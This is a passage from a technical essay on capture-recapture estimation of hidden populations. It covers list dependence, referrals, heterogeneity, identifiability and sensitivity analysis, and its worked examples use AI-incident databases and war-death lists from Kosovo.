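Some patterns of list membership may have no cases. In the three-list example, if no incident were on B and C only, the formula would divide by zero. If no incident were on all three lists, it would estimate zero unseen incidents, however many there were. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (You, van der Laan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the assumption of no highest-order interaction gives a usable estimate only when every observable pattern occurs in the data. There are seven such patterns with three lists and 31 with five, so adding lists can make the problem worse.

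*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) proposes a method that requires fewer patterns to be possible. With five lists, the analyst can fit the model to three of them, using only the cases that are on neither of the other two. Then only seven patterns have to be possible, instead of 31.

More often, analysts leave out the higher-order interactions and fit a simpler model. Even then, a finite estimate may not exist, depending on which patterns are empty, not just how many. In an invented four-list table, Silverman and colleagues showed that emptying two patterns left one model without a valid estimate, but emptying a third restored it. They recommend checking whether an estimate exists for every model when the data are sparse.

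Very sparse data may not be enough to estimate any interactions between lists. In New Orleans, eight organisations listed 185 trafficking victims in total, and 18 of the 28 pairs of lists had nobody in common. Silverman estimated about 1,000 victims when he used a strict threshold for adding interactions. A looser threshold raised the estimate to 3,400, with no finite upper limit.

Pooling the shortest lists can change the estimate drastically. Silverman estimated 60,300 victims from the six Dutch lists (95% interval 53,300 to 68,700), using AIC to add interactions one at a time. When he combined the two shortest lists, the same procedure gave 146,000 (interval 119,400 to 181,000), although the victims were the same people. With a different method, which sorts victims into hidden groups, combining those lists lowered the estimate from 150,300 to 49,100.

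Under the independence model, pooling barely changed the estimate (52,800 before and 52,900 after), so the trouble came from the interactions. Pooling changes the table used for model selection, and in the Dutch data the selected model then came from a long tail of models with very high totals. Pooling can also combine a list that depends strongly on a third list with one that doesn't, and no single interaction describes both.

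Ignoring dependence between lists can distort an estimate even when the results are otherwise stable. The Kosovo data contain 4,400 known deaths on four lists, and at least one death appears in each of the 15 possible combinations of lists. Silverman estimated 14,300 deaths with either threshold for adding interactions between lists, but only 7,400 when he assumed the lists were independent.

### When one list refers cases to another

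In *Recapture or Precapture?* (2014), Jones, Hickman and colleagues studied referrals, which are common in health and social services. They call a case that one list passes to another "precaptured". It's as if a biologist moved some fish from the first catch straight into the second.

In the two-list example with 1,000 incidents, the estimate changes if the database's editors send a random 100 of their 400 incidents to the regulator. The regulator would have found 30 of these anyway, so the referrals add 70 incidents to list B. List B now has 370 incidents, 190 of them shared with list A, and the estimated total falls to 400 × 370 / 190, or about 779.

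With three lists, a pairwise interaction can account for referrals from A to C. But if A and B both refer cases to C, the model with no three-way interaction is wrong even if the lists are otherwise independent. A case stays off C only if A doesn't refer it, B doesn't refer it and C doesn't find it separately. These chances multiply, so A and B remain independent among cases not on C, but they are dependent among cases on C. The odds ratio between A and B therefore differs between the two groups, while in the model it is the same.

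Jones and colleagues simulated this situation with a true total of 200,000. The model with all three pairwise interactions estimated 173,800, with a 95% interval of 170,300 to 177,600. A model that assumed A and B were independent only among cases not on C estimated 198,900. Both models fitted the observed counts perfectly, so their AIC scores were identical. Averaging would have given them equal weight, so it wouldn't have helped either.

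The same thing happened with real data on 192,551 users of heroin or crack cocaine in England in 2009–10, who appeared in records of drug treatment, probation or arrests for possession. Arrested people could be put on probation, and both parts of the justice system referred people to treatment. Four models fitted perfectly and gave totals of 288,000, 373,200, 404,000 and 927,000, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. The usual rule of no three-way interaction selects the highest total, which experts considered infeasible. It would mean that 2.7% of adults aged 15 to 64 used these drugs, more than three times the published estimate. When prison records were added as a fourth list, the best-fitting model gave 1,614,000.

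An absorbing list causes a related problem because the dependence runs in one direction. Schaller and colleagues simulated four lists, one of them absorbing, and found that ordinary log-linear models tended to overestimate the total. Neither AIC nor BIC reliably identified a good model. The researchers recommend modelling the order of events directly, or at least including an interaction between the absorbing list and each of the others in the log-linear model. For stroke patients in north-west England, where one list came from death certificates, a model of the order of events gave an estimate of about 816 cases, compared with about 1,016 from a log-linear model. Adding the interactions barely changed the log-linear estimate, and the true number is unknown.

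### Removing, merging or dropping a list

The best correction is possible when the compilers have recorded which cases were referrals. In the example with 100 referrals, the analyst can exclude those incidents from all the counts. That leaves 300 on A, 270 on B and 90 on both, for an estimate of 300 × 270 / 90 = 900. Adding back the 100 referrals gives the correct total of 1,000.

Deleting the referrals from B but leaving them on A would be a mistake. The estimate would become 400 × 270 / 90, or 1,200, because the deletion would also remove the 30 incidents that the regulator would have found without help. Setting referrals aside is exactly correct only if the editors choose them at random. If they refer the most serious incidents, the remaining ones may be harder to find. Jones and colleagues advise analysts to collect the source of each referral and the date on which each list recorded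 the case, since a regulator's file that predates the database entry can't have come from it.

When one list refers cases to another, nobody recorded the referrals, and a third list is independent of both, the right repair is to merge the first two lists and compare the result with the third. A referred case was already on one of the two lists, so the referral doesn't change which cases the merged list contains. This gives the same estimate as a log-linear model that allows dependence only between those two lists. In the three-list example, merging A and B and comparing the result with C gives 825, as in the table's second row. If there are only two lists, merging them leaves no other list to compare with the result.

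When several lists refer cases to the same list and are otherwise independent of one another, dropping the receiving list is better than merging it with one of the others. In the simulation with a true total of 200,000, dropping the third list and applying the two-list formula to the other two gives about 198,800. Merging the third list with one of the other two gives 160,700, because the remaining list still refers cases to the merged list.

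Neither repair works if the remaining lists are dependent. In a second simulation by Jones and colleagues, also with a true total of 200,000, two pairs of lists were dependent even before the third list referred some of its cases to the first. Dropping the list that received the referrals gives an estimate of about 102,000, which is fewer than the 142,886 people on the three lists. None of the four perfectly fitting log-linear models had an interval that contained the true total. A model built from the actual sequence of dependence and referrals gave 199,800, but an analyst would have had to know how the lists worked to choose it.

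The Agent Incident Registry's team searched several other incident databases for candidates, so the registry is not independent of them. An analyst who already has those databases should leave the registry out of the estimate, even though it may be the most carefully checked list.

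## When some cases are easier to find than others

According to *Capture-Recapture Methods in Epidemiology* (2016), referrals make lists dependent directly, while differences in how easy cases are to find make them dependent indirectly. For example, a public database and a regulator will probably both hear of a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a celebrity, but perhaps neither will hear of an algorithm that miscalculates one person's benefits.

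Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, of which 200 are prominent and 800 are obscure. Each prominent incident has a 0.8 chance of appearing on each list, and each obscure one has a 0.1 chance. Within each group, the lists are independent.

| | Incidents | On list A | On list B | On both | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 200 | 160 | 160 | 128 | 8 |
| Obscure | 800 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 648 |
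| All | 1,000 | 240 | 240 | 136 | 656 |

An analyst who sees only the list counts in the bottom row would estimate a total of 240 × 240 / 136, or about 424. The two lists contain 344 different incidents, so the analyst would estimate 80 unseen incidents when there are actually 656. Chapman's formula gives a 95% interval of about 392 to 453 for the total.

The overlap is large because an incident on B is probably prominent. Of the incidents on B, 57% are also on A, compared with 14% of incidents not on B. The odds ratio between the lists is about 8, although neither compiler influences the other.

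### The size and direction of the error

Write p1 for an incident's chance of being on list A and p2 for its chance of being on list B. On average, A holds N × mean(p1) incidents and B holds N × mean(p2). If the lists are independent for each incident, the expected overlap is N × mean(p1 × p2). Putting these into the two-list formula and dividing by N gives

estimate / truth ≈ (mean p1 × mean p2) / mean(p1 × p2).

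In the example, this is 0.24 × 0.24 / 0.136, or 0.42. If all 1,000 incidents had a 0.24 chance of reaching each list, the lists would be just as long, but they would share only about 58 incidents and the estimate would be right.

The mean of p1 × p2 equals the product of their means plus their covariance, which measures whether the two chances rise and fall together. The estimate is too low if the covariance is positive, too high if it is negative, and about right if it is zero. The covariance is zero when every case has the same chance of appearing on one of the lists, even if the chances on the other list vary.

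Biologists usually find that unequal chances of capture make estimates too low. *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* (Chao, 1987) describes an experiment with 135 rabbits in an enclosure, where two methods that assumed equal chances estimated the population at 96 and 97. Chao also cites an experiment in which Edinburgh's taxis still had unequal chances of being recorded even when the researcher chose the locations at random.

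The opposite error occurs when the same feature makes a case likely to be on one list and unlikely to be on the other. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (Das, Kennedy and Jewell, 2021) gives an example with two equally populous regions. People in the first region have a 90% chance of being on list 1 and a 10% chance of being on list 2, and in the second region the chances are reversed. With 1,000 people in total, each list has 500 names and the lists share 90. The estimate is 500 × 500 / 90, or about 2,778, although the two lists together contain 910 of the 1,000 people.

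Das and Kennedy (2021), in *drpop*, describe a similar problem with two hospitals whose patients tend to go to the nearer one. Lists of AI incidents could differ this way if journalists mostly report on consumer chatbots while a regulator mostly hears about medical software. The lists of victims of Peru's internal conflict are a real example, because a victim's chance of being listed depended on who had killed them, and that effect differed between lists. An analyst therefore can't assume that heterogeneity always makes an estimate too low.

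### Estimating each group separately

The simplest remedy is stratification, which means dividing the cases into groups and estimating each group separately. In the first example, this gives 160 × 160 / 128 = 200 prominent incidents and 80 × 80 / 8 = 800 obscure ones. In the example with two regions, it gives 500 people in each. Stratification works if the lists are independent within each group and at least one list is equally likely to include every case in the group.

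Smaller groups make those conditions more plausible but leave fewer shared cases in each. The estimate of 800 obscure incidents depends on an overlap of eight. If chance had made the overlap five, the estimate would have been 1,280, and with eleven it would have been 582. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) describes an earlier study that divided Peru into 59 regions. Many regions had so little data that the statisticians merged four of their six lists into one, which reduced the combinations of lists a recorded victim could appear on from 63 to 7.

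Stratification also requires a recorded characteristic that separates the groups well. No database has a reliable field for how easy an incident was to find, so an analyst might use the size of the company involved. Suppose that 80% of the prominent incidents involve large companies and 80% of the obscure ones involve small companies. Separate estimates then give about 199 of the 320 incidents at large companies and 288 of the 680 at small companies. The total is 487, not much better than the 424 estimated without stratification. The estimate for small companies is too low because the 40 prominent incidents there account for most of the overlap, even though most incidents in that group are obscure.

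### Using many characteristics at once

An analyst could instead combine several characteristics, or covariates, such as company size, country, language and the number of people harmed. Dividing the data by every combination would leave most groups nearly empty, so Das and colleagues use regression or machine learning to estimate how a case's chance of appearing on each list varies with its covariates. They rely on conditional independence, the assumption that among cases with the same covariates, being on one list does not change the chance of being on the other.

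For each type of case, the calculation uses three shares of the cases already seen: the share on list A (qA), the share on list B (qB) and the share on both (qAB). The chance that a case of that type is on at least one list is

chance of being seen = qAB / (qA × qB).

In the first example, the lists contain 152 different obscure incidents, of which 52.6% are on A, 52.6% are on B and 5.3% are on both. An obscure incident's chance of being seen is therefore 0.053 / (0.526 × 0.526), or 0.19, so each one on the lists represents about 5.3 obscure incidents (1 / 0.19). Each prominent incident has a 0.96 chance of being seen and represents 1.04. Adding these weights over all 344 known incidents gives an estimated total of 1,000.

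With many covariates, the three shares are themselves estimates. Putting them straight into the formula, which is called a plug-in estimate, passes their errors on to the total. Das and colleagues correct for this by giving each known case the weight

(1 / chance of being seen) × (a / qA + b / qB − ab / qAB),

where a is 1 if the case is on A and 0 otherwise, and b is the same for list B. If the shares are right, the second bracket averages 1 and the correction changes nothing on average. If they are slightly wrong, the bracket moves in the direction that offsets most of the error. Suppose the regression puts the share of known obscure incidents on both lists at 5.8% instead of 5.3%, and the other two shares shift to match. The plug-in estimate is then 735 obscure incidents, while the corrected one is 794, much closer to the true 800.

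Das and colleagues call this estimator doubly robust. Its remaining error depends on products of the errors in the separate regressions, so it can be small even if some of the regressions are poor. For example, accurate estimates of qA and qAB are enough. The name can be misleading, because the estimator is not robust to a failure of conditional independence. If the covariates don't include whatever makes incidents prominent, better regressions won't fix the problem. Every type of case must also have some chance of being on both lists.

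Covariates are often missing, especially when two matched records disagree. Analysts commonly fill in the gaps before they estimate the total, but Dulce Rubio and colleagues warn that this can cause substantial bias. Their doubly robust method handles the gaps as part of the estimation. It assumes that, among cases that match on the information that is always recorded, whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. For deaths in Gaza, the method gave a total about 10% below previous estimates. With AI incidents, the assumption would fail if editors left out company size mainly for small companies they could find nothing about.

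### Looking for hidden groups

If nobody has recorded the characteristic that makes some cases easier to find, an analyst can try to infer the groups from the patterns of list membership. Daniel Manrique-Vallier proposed a latent-class model for this in 2016. It assumes that each case belongs to one of several hidden groups, and that within a group the lists are independent and every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list. The model estimates those chances and the size of each group. It allows any number of groups in principle, but starts from an assumption that favours a few large ones.

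Manrique-Vallier and colleagues point out that the model works well with sparse data and allows a hidden group to be likely to appear on one list but unlikely to appear on another. Many models from ecology don't allow such differences between lists, because they assume that some animals are easier to catch on every occasion.

The disadvantage of assuming hidden groups is that different groups can produce the same observed data. *On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, 2020) gives an example with two lists. In the first model, half the cases have about a 0.25 chance of being on each list, and the other half have about a 0.74 chance. In the second, six-sevenths have about a 0.50 chance, and the rest have a 0.99 chance. Both models predict that 44.8% of the known cases are on both lists and 27.6% are on each list alone. But 31.6% of the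 population is unseen in the first model and 21.9% in the second. For 1,000 known cases, the first model implies about 463 unseen cases and the second about 280, and collecting more data of the same kind would not show which is correct.

Aleshin-Guendel proved that the data determine the unseen share only if there are at least twice as many lists as hidden groups. Two groups need at least four lists. The software for Manrique-Vallier's model allows five groups by default, which would need at least ten. Aleshin-Guendel looked at eight published applications and could find the number of groups used in only two. Both used too many groups for their number of lists, and one allowed ten groups with three lists. The other six had fewer than ten lists, so the default of five groups would have been too many for them too.

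### Combining covariates with more lists

Extra lists also allow a weaker assumption about covariates. As the previous section explained, the method in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, by Mateo Dulce Rubio and Edward Kennedy, fits a log-linear model to only some of the lists. The model's terms can also vary with the covariates. They assume that the highest-order interaction among the chosen lists is zero for each type of case.

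The method assumes that two lists chosen by the analyst are independent among cases that have the same covariates and are on no other list. The three-list example in the previous section had 60 incidents on A and B only, 150 on A only and 120 on B only. Without covariates, the method gives 150 × 120 / 60, or 300 unseen incidents. With covariates, the analyst would do the same calculation for each type of incident, using a doubly robust estimator. The third list helps because the assumption no longer has to hold for the incidents on it, which are often the prominent ones.

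Dulce Rubio and Kennedy also show how to replace the assumption with a limit on how wrong it could be. If the odds ratio between A and B among those incidents is between 0.5 and 2, the unseen count could be anywhere from 150 to 600.

### A lower bound

Anne Chao's approach doesn't require identifying the groups, but it gives only a minimum for the unseen count. It uses the number of cases on exactly one list, f1, and the number on exactly two, f2. When f1 is large and f2 is small, many other cases are probably on no list.

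Suppose there are three lists, and each case has its own chance p of being on any one of them. This chance can differ between cases, but for a given case it is the same on every list, and the lists are independent. A case is on no list with probability (1 − p)³, on exactly one with probability 3p(1 − p)², and on exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these up over all the cases in the population gives the expected counts:

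- f0 = sum of (1 − p)³
- f1 = 3 × sum of p(1 − p)²
- f2 = 3 × sum of p²(1 − p)

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that, for any two sets of numbers u and v,

(sum of u × v)² ≤ (sum of u²) × (sum of v²).

Let u be (1 − p) to the power 3/2 and let v be p times the square root of (1 − p). Then u² is (1 − p)³, v² is p²(1 − p), and u × v is p(1 − p)². The inequality becomes

(f1 / 3)² ≤ f0 × (f2 / 3), and so f0 ≥ f1² / (3 × f2).

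In the three-list example, 370 of the 550 known incidents are on one list, 140 are on two and 40 are on all three. The bound is 370² / (3 × 140), or about 326 unseen incidents, for a total of at least 876. Six of the eight log-linear models in the previous section gave unseen counts below this bound, including the independence model selected by BIC. The bound is an estimate with a standard error of about 47, so chance could explain why some of those models fall below it.

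*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) gives the general formula for T lists as (T − 1) / T × f1² / (2 × f2). Chao's original version leaves out the first factor because it was meant for many samples that each catch a small share of the population. With three lists, the original version would give 489 instead of 326. *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) describes an extension that uses regression to include covariates.

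The bound equals the expected unseen count if every case has the same chance of being found, but it can be far too low if the chances differ widely. If a third list like the other two were added to the example of prominent and obscure incidents, about 585 incidents would remain unseen, but the bound would be 155.

Chance can also push the estimated bound above the true number. Chao tested the original formula on 14 sets of sightings of Edinburgh's 420 taxis, with five samples in each set. The estimates averaged about 399 but ranged from 253 to 691, and five were above 420. The better of Chao's two types of 95% interval contained the true number in 13 of the 14 sets.

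The bound fails if a case's chance of being listed differs greatly between lists. In the two-region example, the two-list version gives a lower bound of 1,868 unseen people, but there are only 90. Even when every case is equally easy to find, the bound can fail if one list is much longer than another. For example, two independent lists that cover 50% and 5% of 1,000 cases together miss 475, but the bound is 2,500. The lists in the three-list example contain 300, 250 and 220 incidents, and differences of that size would raise the bound by only about 2% if the lists were otherwise independent. Referrals between lists also violate the bound's assumptions, and practices that keep a case on one list from appearing on another can make the bound much too high.

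### Cases that could not have reached any list

Cases that are very unlikely to be listed make the estimate unreliable, even if the analyst somehow knew every case's chance of being listed. Suppose that 1,000 incidents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on at least one list. On average, one of them is listed, and counting it as 1,000 incidents gives the right total. But there is a 37% chance that none is listed, and then the estimate leaves out all 1,000. If two are listed, the estimate includes 2,000.

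*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) therefore recommends estimating only the observable population, the cases whose chance of being on at least one list exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 10%, there are 1,000 such cases, and each case's chance is known, the typical error is at most about 95 cases. Without a threshold, there may be no limit to the typical error. In practice the analyst must also estimate these chances, which adds error.

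Cases with no chance of appearing on any list are outside the population that the method estimates. For example, a company might secretly use an AI agent on its own servers to reject job applicants. Stratifying the data, adding covariates or modeling hidden groups can't bring such a case into the estimate. Chao's lower bound would still hold, but these cases would not raise it. If a new law let inspectors examine those servers, the estimated total could rise even though no company had deployed anything new.

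## The assumption that the data cannot test

Dependence and heterogeneity are hard to correct for because checking a correction would require data on the cases nobody found. Two models can match every observed overlap exactly and still give totals that differ by any amount. In 1972, Stephen Fienberg assumed that his model of the listed cases also described the unlisted ones, and wrote, "We have no way of checking this assumption." Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues think later analysts have paid too little attention to this assumption, usually adopting it without comment when they choose a model.

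### What the counts can determine

A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed data. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues split it into two parts, one for the number of distinct cases on the lists and one for how those cases divide among the patterns of list membership.

In the three-list example, the lists hold 550 incidents, of which 40 (7%) are on all three lists, 150 (27%) are on A only, and so on. The part of the likelihood for the patterns depends only on these shares, and the lists provide plenty of information about them. The part for the number of listed cases is

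C(N, n) × p0^(N − n) × (1 − p0)^n,

where n is the number of listed cases, N is the true total, p0 is the chance that a case is on no list, and C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n cases from N. This part has two unknowns, N and p0, but only one observed number, n. If p0 is 0.5, a total of 1,100 would explain the 550 incidents. If p0 is 0.9, a total of 5,500 would explain them equally well.

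The estimated total is n / (1 − p0), so the analyst needs a value for p0. The identifying assumption is a formula that gives p0 from the shares of the observed patterns. Binette and Steorts prove that no estimator is guaranteed to approach the true total as the data grow unless the model includes such a formula. The data provide no information about whether the formula is right.

Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, argue that using the complete likelihood, with both parts, can overcome the problem. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues agree that the complete likelihood identifies the total in the textbook sense, but they call that sense misleading here. The likelihood is highest when N is 550 and p0 is zero, because the lists would then be certain to hold exactly 550 incidents. With a total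 of 1,100, the best-fitting p0 gives a 2.4% chance of exactly 550 listed incidents. With a total of 5,500, the chance is 1.8%, and it never falls below 1.7%, however large the total. Maximum likelihood alone would therefore always give an estimate of zero unseen incidents, and the likelihood barely differs between larger totals.

The split also separates the assumptions that data can test from those they can't. An analyst who drops the interaction between B and C from the three-list model makes a claim about listed incidents, which enough of them could refute, but setting the three-way interaction to zero makes no such claim. If two models differ in both respects, comparing their AIC scores won't show which difference changed the estimated total.

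### Six totals from the same 550 incidents

The usual rule for three lists is that there is no three-way interaction. Dulce Rubio and colleagues rely on the general version of this rule to estimate deaths in Gaza. To relax the rule, we can define a factor as the odds ratio between A and B among incidents on C, divided by the same odds ratio among incidents not on C. The unseen count is 800 divided by this factor, which the usual rule sets to 1.

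The odds ratio among incidents on list C is 2.67. If this is twice the odds ratio among the other incidents (a factor of 2), the ratio among the others is 1.33 and the estimate is 400 unseen incidents. If it is half (a factor of 0.5), the ratio among the others is 5.33 and the estimate is 1,600. The analyst could also use a different kind of rule to relate the two odds ratios.

| Identifying assumption | Chance of being on no list | Unseen count | Total |
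|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are independent overall, ignoring C | 27% | 200 | 750 |
| No three-way interaction in a model of the probabilities themselves | 33% | 270 | 820 |
| A and B are independent among incidents not on C | 35% | 300 | 850 |
| The factor is 2 | 42% | 400 | 950 |
| The factor is 1 (the usual rule) | 59% | 800 | 1,350 |
| The factor is 0.5 | 74% | 1,600 | 2,150 |

Every row reproduces all seven observed counts exactly, so no measure of fit can distinguish between them. Because the factor can be any positive number, any unseen count above zero has a model that fits the data perfectly.

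The 270 comes from a rule that You and colleagues discuss. The standard log-linear model expresses the logarithm of each probability as a sum of terms, while this additive rule expresses the probability itself as a sum. Setting the three-way term to zero then means that as many incidents are on an odd number of lists as on an even number, counting zero as even. There are 410 incidents on one or three lists and 140 on two, which leaves 270 on none. You and colleagues find it hard to believe that the logarithmic rule is more realistic, and the additive rule still works when some patterns are empty. But because the choice matters so much, they say the rule should be one known to hold from how the lists were designed.

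### Why longer lists do not help

The same problem arises when cases differ in how easy they are to find. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models of these differences can predict essentially the same data from populations of very different sizes. Even a very large sample would not show which model was right. Statisticians call such a population size non-identifiable.

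Suppose that four lists hold 650 cases: 280 on one list, 180 on two, 120 on three and 70 on all four. Two models can predict these counts exactly and still give different totals. In the first, three-quarters of the population have a 0.25 chance of being on each list and the rest have a 0.75 chance, which gives a total of about 853. In the second, the chances vary smoothly from 0 to 1 following a beta distribution, with many cases close to zero, which gives a total of about 1,280.

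Link gave this example in reply to *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006), which proves that the total is identifiable if the analyst commits to one family of models, such as beta distributions with at least three lists. Link accepted the proof but was not much reassured, because analysts usually choose a family for convenience and can't tell from the data whether they chose well.

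Excluding the cases that are hardest to find doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) constructs two models of six rounds of trapping in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once. One model implies 22 uncaught animals for every 100 caught, and the other implies 15. The threshold that Johndrow and colleagues recommend can therefore limit the error but can't make the total identifiable.

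More data can make the stated intervals less trustworthy. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues simulated two lists of a population with two hidden groups, in which 31.6% of cases were on neither list. They fitted Manrique-Vallier's hidden-group model with the correct number of groups. As the population grew, the model's 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value and contained the true unseen share less often: in about 96% of trials with 2,000 cases, 73% with 10,000, and 27% with 100,000.

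The counts set a minimum on the number of unseen cases if each case has the same chance of being on every list and the lists are otherwise independent. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, therefore considers Link too pessimistic in concluding that without strong assumptions the counts reveal essentially nothing about the unseen cases. For the 650 cases above, the highest minimum the data support is 203 unseen cases, the same number as in the two-group model. Chao's simpler formula gives a minimum of 163. The counts set no maximum, because an analyst can always add to the model a group of cases so hard to find that it barely affects the counts.

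### Deaths in Kosovo

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show how much this matters in practice with four lists of civilians killed in Kosovo between March 20 and June 22, 1999. Three organizations compiled lists from interviews with refugees. The American Bar Association (ABA) listed 1,528 deaths, Human Rights Watch (HRW) listed 685, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe listed 1,786. The fourth list, of 1,910 deaths, came from reports of exhumations for the international war crimes tribunal. Together, the lists contain 4,400 different deaths.

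The original analysis, by Patrick Ball and colleagues in 2002, assumed no four-way interaction. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues preferred to assume that the ABA and HRW lists were independent overall, for the reasons given earlier. This assumption reduces the estimate to the two-list formula. The two lists share 108 deaths, so the estimate is 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,691 deaths.

They then varied each assumption. For the two lists, they tried odds ratios up to 1.43. For the four-way rule, they tried factors between 0.5 and 2, where 1 means no interaction.

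| Assumption | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ABA and HRW independent | 9,691 | 8,074 to 11,308 |
| Odds ratio of 1.11 | 10,534 | 8,738 to 12,330 |
| Odds ratio of 1.25 | 11,588 | 9,568 to 13,607 |
| Odds ratio of 1.43 | 12,942 | 10,636 to 15,249 |
| Four-way factor of 2 | 10,670 | 4,851 to 16,490 |
| No four-way interaction | 16,941 | 5,304 to 28,579 |
| Four-way factor of 0.5 | 29,483 | 6,210 to 52,757 |

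The highest estimate is three times the lowest. A Bayesian version of the analysis gave 9,359 deaths assuming the two lists were independent and 14,071 assuming no four-way interaction. The four-way intervals are wide because that estimate multiplies eight counts and divides by seven others, some of them small. For example, only 18 deaths were on every list except the OSCE's, and one more such death would have raised the estimate by about 700.

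Two surveys that used other data don't settle the question. One estimated 12,000 deaths (interval 5,500 to 18,300) and the other 8,000 (interval 5,800 to 10,200).

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues favour the lower figures because an estimate of 16,941 deaths would require an odds ratio of about 2 between the ABA and HRW lists, which they consider a lot of dependence. Their judgement seems a little too confident. Lum and Ball found positive dependence in nearly all the pairs of Kosovo lists they examined, and their correction for American police killings implied a ratio of about 2.4.

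The published counts also raise a doubt about independence. Among deaths on at least one of the other two lists, the odds ratio between ABA and HRW is 1.13, which is close to independence. But for the total to be 9,691, the ratio among all deaths on neither of those lists has to be about 0.63, which means the two groups of interviewers tended to miss each other's cases there. If the ratio were 1.13 for these deaths too, the total would be about 13,900. Neither ratio can be checked for these deaths, though someone who knew how the interviewers worked might have a good reason to prefer one.

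### Reporting a range

The Kosovo table is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst repeats the estimate under a stated range of assumptions and publishes all the results. Such an analysis is only as informative as the reasons for the range. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues tried odds ratios above 1 because Human Rights Watch had chosen regions partly from refugees' reports. They had no such reason for the four-way factors. They borrowed the limits for those from an earlier study and say that they can't tell whether the values are meaningful.

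This is a reason to base the analysis on an assumption about two or three lists, even when there are more. An expert might be able to say whether a death on one list was up to twice as likely to be on another, but probably not whether a four-way factor could be as high as 2. Ernest Hook and Ronald Regal made a similar choice in 1998, with three lists of spina bifida cases in upstate New York. They thought it more plausible that two of the lists were independent overall than that there was no three-way interaction.

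A sensitivity analysis gives a separate interval for each assumption, and readers may still pick the one in the middle. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020), by Sun and colleagues, combines these intervals into one. The analyst sets limits on the dependence between the lists, and the method gives no single best estimate, only an interval that allows for chance and for any dependence within those limits.

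In the two-list example with 1,000 incidents, suppose an analyst can defend the claim that the odds ratio is between 1 and 2. Ignoring chance, the total is then between 1,000 and 1,420. The 95% interval is about 880 to 1,110 if the odds ratio is 1, and about 1,200 to 1,650 if it is 2. A simple way to combine these intervals is to report the whole range from 880 to 1,650. If the true odds ratio is between 1 and 2, a range built this way will contain the true total at least 95% of the time.

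Even with ten times as many incidents on each list and in the overlap, the range could not be narrower than 10,000 to 14,200. If the analyst knows only that the lists are not negatively dependent, the range has a lower end but no upper end. An analyst with better information about the lists can narrow the range by justifying tighter limits on their dependence.

### Whether to publish an estimate at all

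In the 1820s, Baron de Keverberg objected to what would now be called an identifying assumption. Quetelet wanted to use Laplace's method, which assumes that the ratio of inhabitants to births in some districts holds for the whole country. De Keverberg replied that the ratio depended on too many local circumstances, such as whether a place was rich or poor, urban or rural, for any selection of districts to represent the rest. He concluded that the government should count everyone.

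His advice was reasonable for a government that could carry out a census. It is less helpful for secret killings or unreported AI incidents, which nobody can count directly.

Richard Cormack criticised the use of the method in epidemiology in 1999, and Hook and Regal were among those who replied. Binette and Steorts report that almost exactly the same argument recurred in 2019, over estimates of modern slavery. In 2000, Hook and Regal also proposed a check in which the analyst treats one list as the whole population, uses the other lists to estimate how many of that list's cases they missed, and compares the estimate with the known number.

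In the three-list example, list C has 220 incidents. A and B share 40 of them, A alone has 50 and B alone has 30. If A and B were independent, they would together have missed 50 × 30 / 40, or about 38, of the incidents on C, but they missed 100. The check is worth doing because it exposes a bad assumption about the incidents on C. Passing it would not show that the assumption holds for incidents missing from all three lists, so it doesn't fully answer Cormack.

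Another reply to the critics is that refusing to estimate doesn't avoid assumptions if people then use the raw count as the total. The estimate n / (1 − p0) equals n only if p0 is zero, meaning that nothing is unseen. In Kosovo, this would require four organisations to have found every death between them, although none of them found even half of the 4,400 recorded deaths and 73% of those deaths were on only one list. Chao's lower bound for these lists is about 4,400 unseen deaths, which would make the total at least 8,800. The bound also has assumptions, but they are much easier to believe than the assumption that nobody was missed.

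This is a good reply to the claim that 4,400 people died in total, but it doesn't refute the claim that at least 4,400 did, which requires only that the deaths are real and the records are correctly matched. Cormack's criticism of a particular estimate can therefore be right without anyone having to accept the raw count as the total.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues propose a strict rule that nobody should publish an estimate without justifying an identifying assumption from what they know about the data. They say there is no default to fall back on and admit that this is unsatisfactory. The rule seems right for a single figure, since the analyst could have obtained almost any other figure with an equally good fit. But it is hard to apply because people can disagree about what counts as a justification, as the ABA and HRW lists show.

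An analyst who can't defend the assumption that two lists are independent may still be able to defend the weaker claim that they are not negatively dependent, and can then publish a minimum estimate of the total. If even that claim is doubtful, the analyst can still report that there were at least as many cases as have been confirmed.

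## War deaths and trafficking victims: estimates that were disputed or checked

Statisticians have published many estimates without being able to test the identifying assumption. Occasionally, new evidence became available later. In Peru, this was a government list longer than any the first analysts had used, and in Gaza, it was a household survey. Nobody has found comparable evidence about trafficking victims in the United Kingdom, so statisticians have tested the method there on smaller groups whose size they already knew.

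### Peru's truth commission

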